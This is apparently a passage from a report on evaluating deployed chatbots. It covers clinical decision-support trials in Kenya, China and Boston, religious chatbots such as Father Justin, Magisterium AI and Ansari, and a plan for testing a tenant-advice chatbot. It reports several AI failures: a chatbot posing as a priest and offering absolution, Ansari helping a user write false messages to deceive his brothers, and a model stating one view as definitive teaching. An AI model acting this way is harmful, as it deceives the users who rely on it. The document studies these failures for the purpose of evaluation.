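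Research on newer systems hasn't yet shown whether they manage this. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to home care. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test had forced the model to answer A, B, C or D and kept it from asking questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in exam form and as patient-style messages. Their objection is a good one, but their patients were simulated too. Neither study measured what real people decided after reading the replies, so researchers still need to repeat the Oxford trial with current models.

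### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, gave its AI tool to clinicians instead of patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which combines GPT-4o with instructions about Penda's clinics and a summary of clinical guidelines. When a clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the model reviews it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can keep the original decision.

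From January to April 2025, half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had AI Consult, chosen in a way equivalent to random assignment. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult and how many visits it took to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period | Visits per error avoided, main period |
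|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 13.9 |

These reductions are relative. The last two columns imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so by the panel's standard roughly half of the visits still involved a treatment error. The doctors also found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where the tool's last check of the treatment came back green.

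Getting clinicians to use the tool took a lot of work. In an earlier version, they had to click a button to ask for feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but in testing it gave too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history, so Penda set a more lenient threshold. Staff who shadowed clinicians after the launch found the tool was often too slow to be useful, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

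At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as the comparison group, whose software recorded the alerts without showing them. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The fall in diagnostic and treatment errors also became much larger after the first month. Penda improved the software and the coaching at around the same time, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

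OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors graded the clinicians' notes, so some of the improvement could reflect fuller notes rather than better care, although the panel did find fewer wrong prescriptions. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

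### Did Penda's patients do better?

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested almost the same tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

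After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had an estimated five or so fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients than the control group. The adjustment matters because one clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so the trial didn't show a benefit but didn't rule out a modest one. The researchers had planned for a halving of treatment failures, which is a lot to expect in clinics where most patients recover anyway. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and clinicians who used it wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

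An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified 71.6% of the time. Clinicians in this trial were free to overrule good advice as well as bad, and nobody offered them extra incentives to use the tool.

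### Chatbots that talk to patients before a doctor does

In several trials published in 2026, patients used a chatbot and then saw a doctor. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 participants at two hospitals in western China. Patients used PreA on their phones before seeing a specialist. It asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 minutes without it, and patients who used it found it easier to communicate with the doctor. PreA saved time for doctors but not for patients, who spent another three and a half minutes using it.

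Patients who used PreA alone did as well as those who had help from staff. Specialists rated PreA's reports much higher than the usual reports for coordinating care, but the usual reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial didn't measure whether patients' health improved.

Before the trial, the team used simulated patients to compare two versions of PreA. Patients, nurses, doctors and health workers had helped to design both, but one had extra training on 515 recordings of real local consultations. That version did much worse because it learned the shortcuts of overworked doctors. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases where one was needed, and it picked up the doctors' unfriendly tone.

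Another Chinese trial addressed the difficulty Oxford's participants had in knowing what to say. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomly gave some of 2,113 residents video lessons of 30 seconds or less before they used a chatbot, on skills such as starting and steering the conversation. Assessors scored how well each person's side of the conversation showed an understanding of their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, and people over 40 gained about twice as much as younger people. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial shows that the lessons helped people talk to it, but not that the chatbot was better than ordinary care.

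*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE in Boston with 100 patients who had urgent care appointments. AMIE asks follow-up questions, gives the patient a summary to correct, and then suggests possible diagnoses. Among the 98 patients who attended their appointments, the final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and at the top in 56%.

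A doctor watched every conversation over a video link and could stop it if the patient was at risk, but none had to. Doctors did step in with remarks three times, once because AMIE had said that a past operation was in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they corrected or added to as many as six chats. The lack of stops is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of safety, because if one conversation in 50 needed stopping, a set of 100 would still include none of these about 13% of the time. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the study's journal publication in October.

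The study had no comparison group and took only patients whom clinic staff had judged not to need emergency care. It also excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. Two people with excluded problems still reached AMIE because the reason listed for their appointment wasn't what they wanted to discuss. A hospital that limits its chatbot to low-risk patients should expect some higher-risk patients to reach it too.

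### What doctors' marks can tell a hospital

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so a hospital choosing a model will probably look first at test scores. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes one of the best-known tests, OpenAI's HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and an automatic grader checks the model's reply against them. The best models' average scores doubled within a year. But worst-case scores, which count the poorest of several replies to the same conversation, were about a third lower, and the models handled emergencies and missing information unreliably.

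HealthBench can help a hospital rule out a weak model and identify subjects that need extra testing. It doesn't include the hospital's own instructions, documents or patients. It can check whether a model asks a sensible question, but because its conversations are fixed in advance, it can't test whether a frightened patient would give a useful answer.

A model's test score can miss differences between chatbots built on it, as a small Korean trial shows. Hwang (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, had 15 clinical experts mark four models on 60 questions from patients. GPT-4o did best, so the team used it to build two chatbots for people on dialysis. Both used the same knowledge base, and one also used the patient's clinical details. After four weeks, patients with the personalised chatbot reported less unmet need for information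 about their medicines than patients with the general one (2.93 against 3.86 on a five-point scale). GPT-4o's marks could not have predicted this difference, because both chatbots used the same model. The personalised chatbot did not do significantly better than standard care, but with only 14 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

Having doctors mark the hospital's own chatbot would be more informative, but doctors often disagree. In the first Penda study, two doctors independently marked 1,387 of the visits. Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is how often the markers agreed and *c* is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.223 for treatment errors. About half of the visits had such an error, so the doctors would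 have agreed about 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.223 therefore means they agreed about 61% of the time.

Disagreement between doctors who mark a chatbot's answers matters less when comparing two large groups, because it affects both, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether a particular answer was safe. A hospital that relies on one doctor's marks may approve answers that a colleague would reject.

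### Who reads the answer, and who can correct it

An imperfect answer seems much safer when the person who receives it can check it. Penda's clinicians could compare an alert with the patient in front of them. Oxford's participants had only the chatbot's reply and a description of symptoms, and they often couldn't tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Maxwell recognised Tessa's advice as dangerous because of her own history, but a younger user might not have.

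That protection depends on the person reading the answer. In the Boston study, doctors said in 16 of 60 survey responses that they hadn't had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the chatbot's mistakes should measure how often they open the report, as Penda did with its red alerts.

Testing with real users also uncovered problems that no set of medical questions would have revealed. Penda found the slow responses by watching clinicians at work. Li and colleagues found in a pilot that only 4 out of 10 people in mountainous areas could complete a consultation, because of poor network connections, and they redesigned the software to handle weak connections.

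The successful projects also gave their chatbots easier jobs, so supervision can't fully explain their success. PreA and AMIE collected information from people who were about to see a doctor anyway. The Oxford chatbots had to help people decide whether to see one at all, and someone wrongly told not to may not see a doctor who would have corrected the mistake. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, which found that questions about personal symptoms are more common in the evening and at night, when many clinics are closed.

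## Can a religious chatbot be faithful to its tradition?

Testers have to judge a religious chatbot by comparing its answers with texts and with the views of the people a community trusts to interpret them, because nobody can check a ruling on prayer or the sacraments by its outcome. With a medical chatbot, researchers can at least find out whether patients got better, even when doctors disagree about its advice.

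Exact wording matters more in religion than in most fields. A benefits chatbot can safely put guidance into simpler words, but someone who asks for a verse of scripture wants the verse itself. They may also need to know exactly where a saying comes from. Muslim scholars, for example, grade hadiths, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or silently approved, as authentic, good, weak or fabricated, according to the evidence that they go back to him. A chatbot that makes up a plausible hadith therefore gives a false statement religious authority.

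Believers also disagree about who can say what is right. The Catholic Church has a central teaching authority, the magisterium, but Catholics still argue about which of its statements are final. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, which accept one another as valid but sometimes give different rulings. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a test of Islamic knowledge, gives the example of saying the five daily prayers in congregation. The Shafi'i school treats this as a duty of the community, the Hanbali school as a duty of each individual, and the Maliki school as recommended. A chatbot that gave any one of these answers would be wrong for some Sunni Muslims.

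### Father Justin

In 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the Catholic faith, launched a chatbot presented as a priest called Father Justin. It claimed to be a real priest and offered absolution, the forgiveness of sins that only an ordained priest can give. Within days Catholic Answers changed the character to a layman.

The chatbot Father Justin could have answered every doctrinal question correctly and still have done harm, because a user who believed its absolution was real might not have gone to confession. A test of doctrinal questions could easily have missed this problem. A tester would have had to ask the chatbot whether it was a priest, or start confessing to it, to find the problem.

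The title "Father" probably made the failure more likely. In the text that models learn from, a character called "Father" who hears a confession usually absolves the person, so a system prompt that sets up such a character makes words of absolution more likely. Making Justin a layman weakens that association but doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will never offer absolution, so Catholic Answers would still need to test for it.

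### A Catholic answer engine

The Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders launched Magisterium AI through his company Longbeard in July 2023. The chatbot draws its answers from a large database of Catholic documents and doesn't impersonate anyone. Sanders wants to make Church teaching available to anyone, on any device and in their own language. He has said the tool is mainly for people who teach the faith, such as priests preparing homilies and parents instructing their children.

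In *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, Ang (2025) studied the chatbot with Longbeard's help. The company gave him confidential material, including its investor presentation and a feedback form with more than 350 responses, and Sanders commented on an earlier draft. By April 2025, about 510,000 people had used Magisterium AI and sent it just over two million prompts. These figures are good evidence of demand, but they don't show whether the answers were right.

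Ang also asked the chatbot three difficult questions. One was how to reconcile Pope Francis's 2024 remark that all religions are paths to God with Church documents that teach there is one true religion. He found the answers nuanced and well considered on the whole, though they sometimes drew on too few sources. Three questions are too few to establish a success rate, but the one about Pope Francis is well chosen because a chatbot that simply repeated the closest passage would give only one side.

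Longbeard's collection grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to 26,323 in April 2025. Ang argues that a Catholic AI needs more than documents: it also needs a grasp of theology as a whole and of how language and culture change. A practical reason to agree is that searching by similarity of meaning doesn't account for a document's authority or date. If an article in a theological journal matches a question more closely than a papal document does, the search will rank the article first unless the developers have labelled the documents and set the software to use the labels.

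### The question about women deacons

Something like this may have happened when Phyllis Zagano, a scholar who has long argued for women deacons, tested Magisterium AI. She reported in the National Catholic Reporter that she asked it three times what the Catholic Church teaches about women deacons. The chatbot replied that the Church "definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons" and cited two recent articles from a conservative academic journal.

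Zagano objected that the chatbot had presented opinion as fact. It said that deacons, like priests and bishops, represent Christ as head of the Church, whereas the Church describes deacons as representing Christ the servant. It said that no woman had ever been sacramentally ordained as a deacon, which she considers contrary to all the evidence. It also implied that Pope Francis's statements against women priests applied to women deacons, although the synod, a worldwide consultation he had called, was treating the question of women deacons as open.

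Opponents of ordaining women as deacons also have serious arguments. Church law reserves ordination, including as a deacon, to baptised men. Opponents say that deacons, priests and bishops all receive the same sacrament, so the reasons for an all-male priesthood extend to deacons. They also say that deaconesses in the early Church had a different role and did not receive that sacrament. In December 2025 the Vatican published the conclusions of a commission that opposed ordaining women as deacons but said a definitive judgement was not yet possible.

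On that account, Magisterium AI was right about the Church's current position but wrong to call it definitive, a word Catholics use for teaching that they must accept permanently. A better answer would have been that the Church does not ordain women as deacons but has not ruled definitively on the matter, and that theologians disagree about the history. If the journal articles made the claims that the chatbot repeated, its answer was faithful to the documents it retrieved, but it wrongly presented two scholars' opinions as the Church's teaching.

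Some people object to Magisterium AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) mentions critics who value the struggle to find meaning, alone or in a community, and think a chatbot spoils it.

### How Ansari finds its answers

Ansari is an assistant for Muslims that its developers have documented in unusual detail (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026, *Ansari*). Between June 2023 and March 2026, it handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages, through a website, mobile apps and WhatsApp.

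Ansari uses agentic retrieval. Its foundation model can search the Qur'an, collections of hadiths, an encyclopedia of Islamic law of about 18,000 pages, and an encyclopedia of commentary on the Qur'an. The searches return exact references that the model can cite, such as a verse number or a hadith's collection, number and grade. The software allows at most ten searches per question and three in a row of the same source. After that, the model must answer as well as it can from what it has found, which could encourage it to guess if the searches have failed.

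The system prompt sets religious policy as well as style. It identifies Ansari as an assistant in the Sunni tradition and instructs it to cite the Qur'an, hadiths and the legal encyclopedia only from search results. Ansari must not attribute a view to a scholar without specific evidence, and it must say when it is unsure of a hadith. Where scholars disagree, it should present the main positions and give prominence to any consensus, without declaring one legitimate view correct. If someone is in a mental health crisis, it should give helpline numbers first. The developers publish the prompt, so Muslims can see any of these choices they dislike, whereas users of America.gov can't see the equivalent choices.

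Kadous and colleagues say that the documents limit what Ansari may say. But part of that limit is only an instruction, and nothing in the design they describe prevents the model from writing a hadith from memory. About 65% of Ansari's answers cite primary sources. Some of the others are replies to greetings or off-topic questions, which don't need a citation, so the share of religious answers without one would be a more useful figure.

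The developers also sorted a random sample of 10,000 conversations by what users wanted. Requests for practical rulings were about as common as requests to understand the religion. Users asked, for example, whether they could have an anaesthetic while fasting or eat food from a shared platter. Imams and teachers used Ansari heavily to draft sermons and lessons, so one mistake could reach a whole congregation through someone they trust.

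In one check during Ramadan, people rated Ansari's answers to 34 questions. They found no hallucinations, gave an average score of 4.41 out of 5, and found references in 82% of the answers. Kadous and colleagues consider the lack of hallucinations their most important result, but accept that 34 questions are too few to guarantee anything. Ansari also scored 80% and 78% on two exams from an Islamic institute in Chicago, without access to the course materials.

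Of 1,914 pieces of user feedback on Ansari, 85.5% were positive, and many of the reported failures were mundane. The most common complaints were that it got stuck in loops, made plain mistakes or didn't answer the question. It also gave the previous year's dates for Ramadan. The month moves about 11 days earlier each year, so anyone who relied on those dates would have started fasting late. The developers recommend taking such facts from an outside source instead of relying on the model. A calendar program would fix most of the problem, though Muslim communities sometimes start Ramadan on different days because they decide in different ways when the new moon has appeared.

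### Do Ansari's additions improve on the model underneath?

Three tests compare Ansari with foundation models that lack its documents and instructions. *IslamicMMLU* has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Qur'an, hadiths and Islamic law. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) has 718 questions based on 38 legal texts from seven schools, including Shia ones. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) uses two models to mark the advice that assistants give to people with moral or religious dilemmas. Waleed Kadous is the first author of both the Ansari and *JaleesBench* papers, so *JaleesBench* is not independent of Ansari's makers.

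| Test | Model inside Ansari | Ansari | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IslamicMMLU*: correct | Probably Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.2% | Gemini 3 Flash: 93.8% |
| *IslamicLegalBench*: correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5% | GPT-5: 67.7% |
| *IslamicLegalBench*: hallucinations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.4% | GPT-5: 21.3% |
| *IslamicLegalBench*: false premises challenged | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1% | GPT-5: 82.4% |
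| *JaleesBench*: score from −1 to +1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.48 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: −0.26 |

Only the last row compares Ansari with the same model on its own. In the other rows, a difference could come from Ansari's documents and instructions, the choice of model, or both.

The lead on *IslamicMMLU* is only 0.4 points, and a newer version of Gemini might have produced it without any help. Ansari did better than Gemini 3 Flash on hadiths (95.8% against 93.0%) but worse on law (87.2% against 89.1%), even though it can search a large legal encyclopedia. The test is also easier than a real conversation, because the questions are multiple-choice and the model only has to recognise the right answer. In the questions on grading hadiths, the "fabricated" examples were lines from Arabic poems, which are probably easier to spot than a forgery written to sound like the Prophet. Abdelaal and colleagues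 discourage using the scores to market a chatbot as an authoritative adviser.

The hallucination rates on *IslamicLegalBench* are surprisingly high for both systems, partly because Elmahjub and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, along with partly correct answers that contain invented material. So Ansari's 21.4% isn't the share of answers in which it made up a source. But its documents don't seem to have helped much, probably partly because many of the questions are about the contents of a particular classical law book, while Ansari searches an encyclopedia.

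GPT-5's 3.2-point lead in correct answers is less reliable than it looks, because the overall score weights all 13 tasks equally, though the smallest has five questions and the largest has 267. One more correct answer in the smallest task would raise the overall score by 1.5 points, so about two answers there could account for the lead.

For the false-premise test, Elmahjub and colleagues put mistakes into 51 questions. One question asked for the eight conditions that the jurist Abu Hanifa required for a type of advance-payment sale, when the source gives six. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Ansari challenged 49 of the 51 false premises and GPT-5 challenged 42. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from the same family as the one Ansari uses, challenged 47 without any religious documents. Most of Ansari's advantage over GPT-5 may therefore come from its Gemini model.

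### The same model with and without the additions

*JaleesBench* takes its name from an Arabic word for a companion, and from a hadith that compares good company to a perfume seller and bad company to a man working a blacksmith's bellows. Each of its 140 scenarios begins with a dilemma. In one, a colleague keeps taking credit for the user's work, and the user wants to tell the team what the colleague is really like. After receiving advice, the user pushes back once, perhaps by insisting that everyone says it's fine or saying "if you cared about me you'd help". Two models mark the advice by comparing it with scriptural texts from a 13th-century collection. Harmful advice scores −1, advice that makes no difference to the user scores 0, and the best advice scores +1.

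Ansari's lead of 0.74 over Gemini 3.5 Flash is large, but much of it depends on whether the systems are told that the user is Muslim. In 98 of the scenarios, anybody could face the dilemma and nothing told Gemini that the user was Muslim, whereas Ansari treats its users as Muslim by default. When Kadous and Olsen told both systems that the user was a practising Muslim, Gemini's score rose to +0.28 and Ansari's to +0.53, so the gap fell to 0.25. A general assistant can score lower on this test for leaving religion out of its reply to a stranger, but that doesn't necessarily make its advice bad.

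Kadous and Olsen then gave both systems a one-page guide to being a good companion. Gemini scored +0.70 and Ansari +0.66. On this test, at least, a page of instructions improved the model's score as much as Ansari's documents and system prompt together.

Ansari's documents helped with some points of ritual, where it was more likely than Gemini to keep to the exact ruling when the user insisted. In other cases they made the advice worse. One user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by telling each that the other had said affectionate things about him, which neither had. Ansari found a genuine text that permits a kind lie to make peace, told the user that the plan was "highly praised" and wrote the false messages. Gemini, working from the guide's rule against inventing quotations, refused and suggested truthful messages instead. Checking Ansari's citation would not have exposed the problem,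 because Ansari's mistake was in how it applied the text.

Ansari gained more from a different instruction. Kadous and Olsen added to its system prompt that it could soften its tone with an insistent or hurt user, but should not withdraw sound advice. They tried this on ten new scenarios and then on all 140, where Ansari's score rose from +0.48 to +0.84 with the same documents and model. The instruction could also make a bad first answer harder to correct. The user with the estranged brothers, for example, might have had trouble talking Ansari out of its plan.

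These scores come from two language models, which placed an answer in the same band, out of five, 66% of the time. Scholars have not yet formally reviewed the scenarios, the choice of texts or the marking. Kadous and Olsen say this review must happen before anyone uses the results to say what good religious advice is.

### Quotations and missing references

Religious chatbots may leave out references more often than they invent scripture, though invention is the most alarming failure. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) collected answers that people in Australia and the United Kingdom had received when they asked general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, about Islam. The answers often named one of the best-known hadith collections without giving the hadith number, or referred to "scholars" without identifying any. References that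 appeared to be invented were rare.

The evidence for this is thin. Akbar and colleagues describe the problems as "common" or "rare" without giving counts, and they base their conclusions on 25 of their 50 questions because they didn't receive complete answers to the rest. The pattern is plausible, though, and it affects how a deployer should test. A marker who looks only for invented hadiths would pass an answer that names just a collection of thousands of hadiths, where a user would struggle to find the right one. A deployer should count an answer as incomplete if a reader couldn't look up its source.

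Better retrieval can help with both accuracy and references. In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) built IslamicFaithQA, a test of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English. Each question has one short correct answer, which the model has to write instead of choosing from a list. Qwen3-4B, a small model the researchers had first trained on Islamic material, got 30.8% right without retrieval, 38.9% when software supplied five verses of the Qur'an, and 48.9% when it could search and read the verses for itself (agentic retrieval). A larger Arabic model, Fanar-2-27B, reached 57.3% with agentic retrieval, the best result in the study.

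One question asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins. Qwen3-4B confused dawn with sunrise when it used ordinary retrieval, but with agentic retrieval it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited a verse. The difference matters during Ramadan, when the daily fast starts at dawn, because someone who kept eating until sunrise would break the fast.

Agentic retrieval also reduced the need to abstain. Bhatia and colleagues looked at 36 questions that the model failed with ordinary retrieval but got right with agentic retrieval. With ordinary retrieval, it had left 24 of them unanswered and answered 12 wrongly. The count leaves out any questions on which agentic retrieval did worse. Agentic retrieval also increased the response time from about half a second to three and a half seconds. The scores are approximate, because the automatic judge agreed with human markers only 79% of the time.

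When the search still finds nothing, declining to answer is often safest, but models seldom decline. Ansari declined only 0.4% of the questions on *IslamicLegalBench*, although it got 11.2% wrong and another 23.9% only partly right. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier test on Islamic worship in which a version of Gemini instead declined 90% of the questions and got only 1% wrong.

YouVersion, which makes a widely used Bible app, decided not to launch a chatbot. Its chief executive, Bobby Gruenewald, has said that AI models misquote the Bible between 15% and 60% of the time. A range that wide is hard to interpret without knowing which models were tested, what they were asked for and how strict the marking was. If a user asks for the first verse of Psalm 23 in the New International Version ("The Lord is my shepherd, I lack nothing") and the model gives the older "I shall not want" from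 the King James Version, a strict marker would count that as a misquotation, while a lenient one would accept it as a real translation of the right verse. The rate could also be much higher for obscure passages than for famous ones.

Whatever the true rate of misquotation is, software can prevent most of it. As with the benefits office's £300, a program can supply the exact text. The model outputs only a reference, such as Psalm 23:1, and the program inserts the verse from the user's chosen translation. The program should also block any quotation the model writes itself, or at least compare it with the stored text. The model could still choose an unsuitable verse or explain it badly, so YouVersion might have good reasons not to launch a chatbot.

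### Marking answers when authorities disagree

A disputed question is easiest to mark when it asks what a named authority holds. "Must I pray in congregation?" has several defensible answers, but a marker can look up the answer to "What is the Shafi'i position on praying in congregation?" *IslamicLegalBench* uses many questions like the latter. When two experts in Islamic law separately marked 140 answers to its harder questions, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73, far above the 0.223 for the doctors who looked for treatment errors in Penda's clinics. The experts also had reference answers to mark against and the doctors did not, so the comparison is better evidence about the method of marking than about the two professions.

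Written answers still need checking. *IslamicMMLU* used language models to extract legal rulings from an encyclopedia and turn them into questions. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed a sample of 213 and approved 207. Two of the three he rejected attributed a ruling to the wrong school of law.

Users often don't name a school. To find out which school models favour when none is named, Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 800 questions, each with four correct options, one from each school. Gemini 3 Flash chose the four schools' answers almost equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. Ansari leaned towards the Shafi'i school, even though its system prompt tells it not to take sides between legitimate positions. The lean could come from its documents, its instructions or its foundation model. It may also be less visible in ordinary use, where Ansari can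 describe several positions instead of having to choose a single option.

Deployers shouldn't necessarily aim for an even split. If a chatbot gives only one answer and chooses equally among four schools that disagree, a Maliki user will get another school's ruling three times out of four. A chatbot would serve users better by asking which school they follow, or by giving all four positions and naming the school that holds each. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Malaysian scholars similarly recommend that a chatbot either state which tradition it follows or give answers from several.

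A deployer can turn this into a marking scheme. For a disputed question, a good answer might have to include the main positions, attribute each one correctly and avoid presenting any of them as settled. Magisterium AI's answer about women deacons would fail on the last point. Markers who disagree about ordaining women could still agree on that, provided they agreed on what the Church has formally decided.

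Someone still has to choose which positions count as the main ones, and that is a religious judgement. *IslamicMMLU* leaves out Shia schools, IslamicFaithQA avoids questions with several valid answers, and Ansari describes itself as Sunni. Each decision is reasonable, but a chatbot with excellent scores on these tests could still be unsuitable for a Shia Muslim. The deployer should ask the community's scholars to make these choices before testing begins, and should tell users what the scholars decided.

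According to Elmahjub and colleagues, the council of Nahdlatul Ulama in Indonesia forbids chatbots to issue fatwas, which are formal religious rulings. They also describe a robot in Saudi Arabia that uses only fatwas that have already passed review and connects the user to a scholar when a question falls outside them. Tests could show whether the robot picks the right fatwa and quotes it accurately, but not whether the scholars behind the fatwa were right or whether a particular Muslim ought to follow them.

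## What should be tested before launch, and who should mark the answers?

Suppose a small charity that advises private tenants in England wants a chatbot for its website. It has four housing advisers, a dozen volunteers and about a hundred factsheets, and one volunteer has already built a chatbot that answers from the factsheets. The charity has an easier job than the makers of a religious chatbot, because most questions about tenancy law have an answer that a qualified adviser can look up. But it should still decide what counts as a good reply before anyone reads the chatbot's replies, because testers who read them first may accept whatever sounds reasonable.

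### What the chatbot must, may and must not say

The advisers, rather than the volunteer who built the chatbot, should write a page or two of rules. For example, the chatbot must give the emergency number to anyone whose landlord has locked them out. It may explain how deposit protection works, but it must not predict whether a tenant will win in court, or advise on a tenancy in Scotland, where the law is different. Each rule should be specific enough for two advisers to agree on whether a reply breaks it, such as "never give a notice period without asking whether the landlord lives in the same home" rather than "be careful about evictions".

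The advisers also need to decide what kind of reply each test question calls for. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 2,000 questions about renting in New South Wales, Australia, and allows four kinds of reply: answering, asking for a missing fact, declining, and referring the person to someone who can help. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating and who doesn't say where they live. A reply that tells the tenant they have 30 days to file a claim fails, because it states a deadline before establishing which law applies. "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" fails too, although nothing in it is false. The charity would probably want its chatbot to ask where the tenant lives.

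### Collecting the questions

The charity's inbox, helpline notes and website searches contain hundreds of real questions. The volunteer should take a random sample of these, removing personal details but keeping the spelling mistakes. If he picks the ones that look interesting instead, the test will be harder or easier than real use, and he won't be able to tell which.

A random sample can easily miss rare emergencies. If one question in 500 comes from someone whose landlord has just changed the locks, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. The advisers should therefore write their own questions, some to test particular weaknesses and others to cover situations where a bad answer would be dangerous. Results for the dangerous situations should be reported separately, because one disastrous reply would hardly change an average.

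| Kind of question | Example | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "How much deposit can my landlord ask for?" | Gives the usual limit of five weeks' rent and links to the factsheet |
| Rare but dangerous | "hes changed the locks and ive got the kids with me" | Gives the emergency number first |
| False premise | "How much notice must he give before he changes the locks?" | Explains that notice isn't enough and that he normally needs a court order |
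| Missing fact | "How long have I got to move out?" | Asks about the tenancy and any notice the tenant has received |
| Out of scope | "My flat is in Glasgow. Can they put the rent up?" | Says the charity covers only England and names a Scottish service |
| Reserved for staff | "Will I win if I take him to court?" | Refers the tenant to an adviser |

Each of these needs several wordings, since New York's auditors found that even a change of word order affected MyCity's replies. A language model can help write them. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which develops tests for Dutch government use, had models suggest questions as if from people of different ages, backgrounds and digital skills, in language ranging from simple to complex. People then filtered and corrected the suggestions. The charity's advisers would need to do the same, because a small change in wording can alter the right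 answer. For example, changing "I rent a room in a flat" to "I'm a lodger" changes which legal rights apply. If the charity expects questions in Polish or Bengali, someone who speaks the language should mark those replies.

The volunteer should also ask some questions several times in exactly the same words, as DevelopSense's *just the facts please* (2026) recommends after a trial of Zoom's support chatbot. When asked several times for the current version of Zoom, the chatbot once named a version that was well out of date, and another time wrongly indicated that Zoom's support pages didn't list the current one.

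Some tests need to be whole conversations. A volunteer might play a tenant who asks about a deposit, mentions in passing that the landlord lives upstairs, and ten messages later asks about notice. The chatbot passes only if its answer about notice takes into account where the landlord lives. Organisations with more money can have a language model play the user, but the simulated user can make mistakes. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants this way and had to rerun 12% of the conversations because of errors by the simulated caller, which had usually strayed from its assigned behaviour.

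### Keeping some questions hidden

The volunteer will run the test and adjust the system prompt until the failures disappear. By then, the score on those questions will be a poor guide to how the chatbot will handle new ones. One of the charity's trustees should therefore keep perhaps half of the questions hidden from the volunteer and run them once the chatbot is finished.

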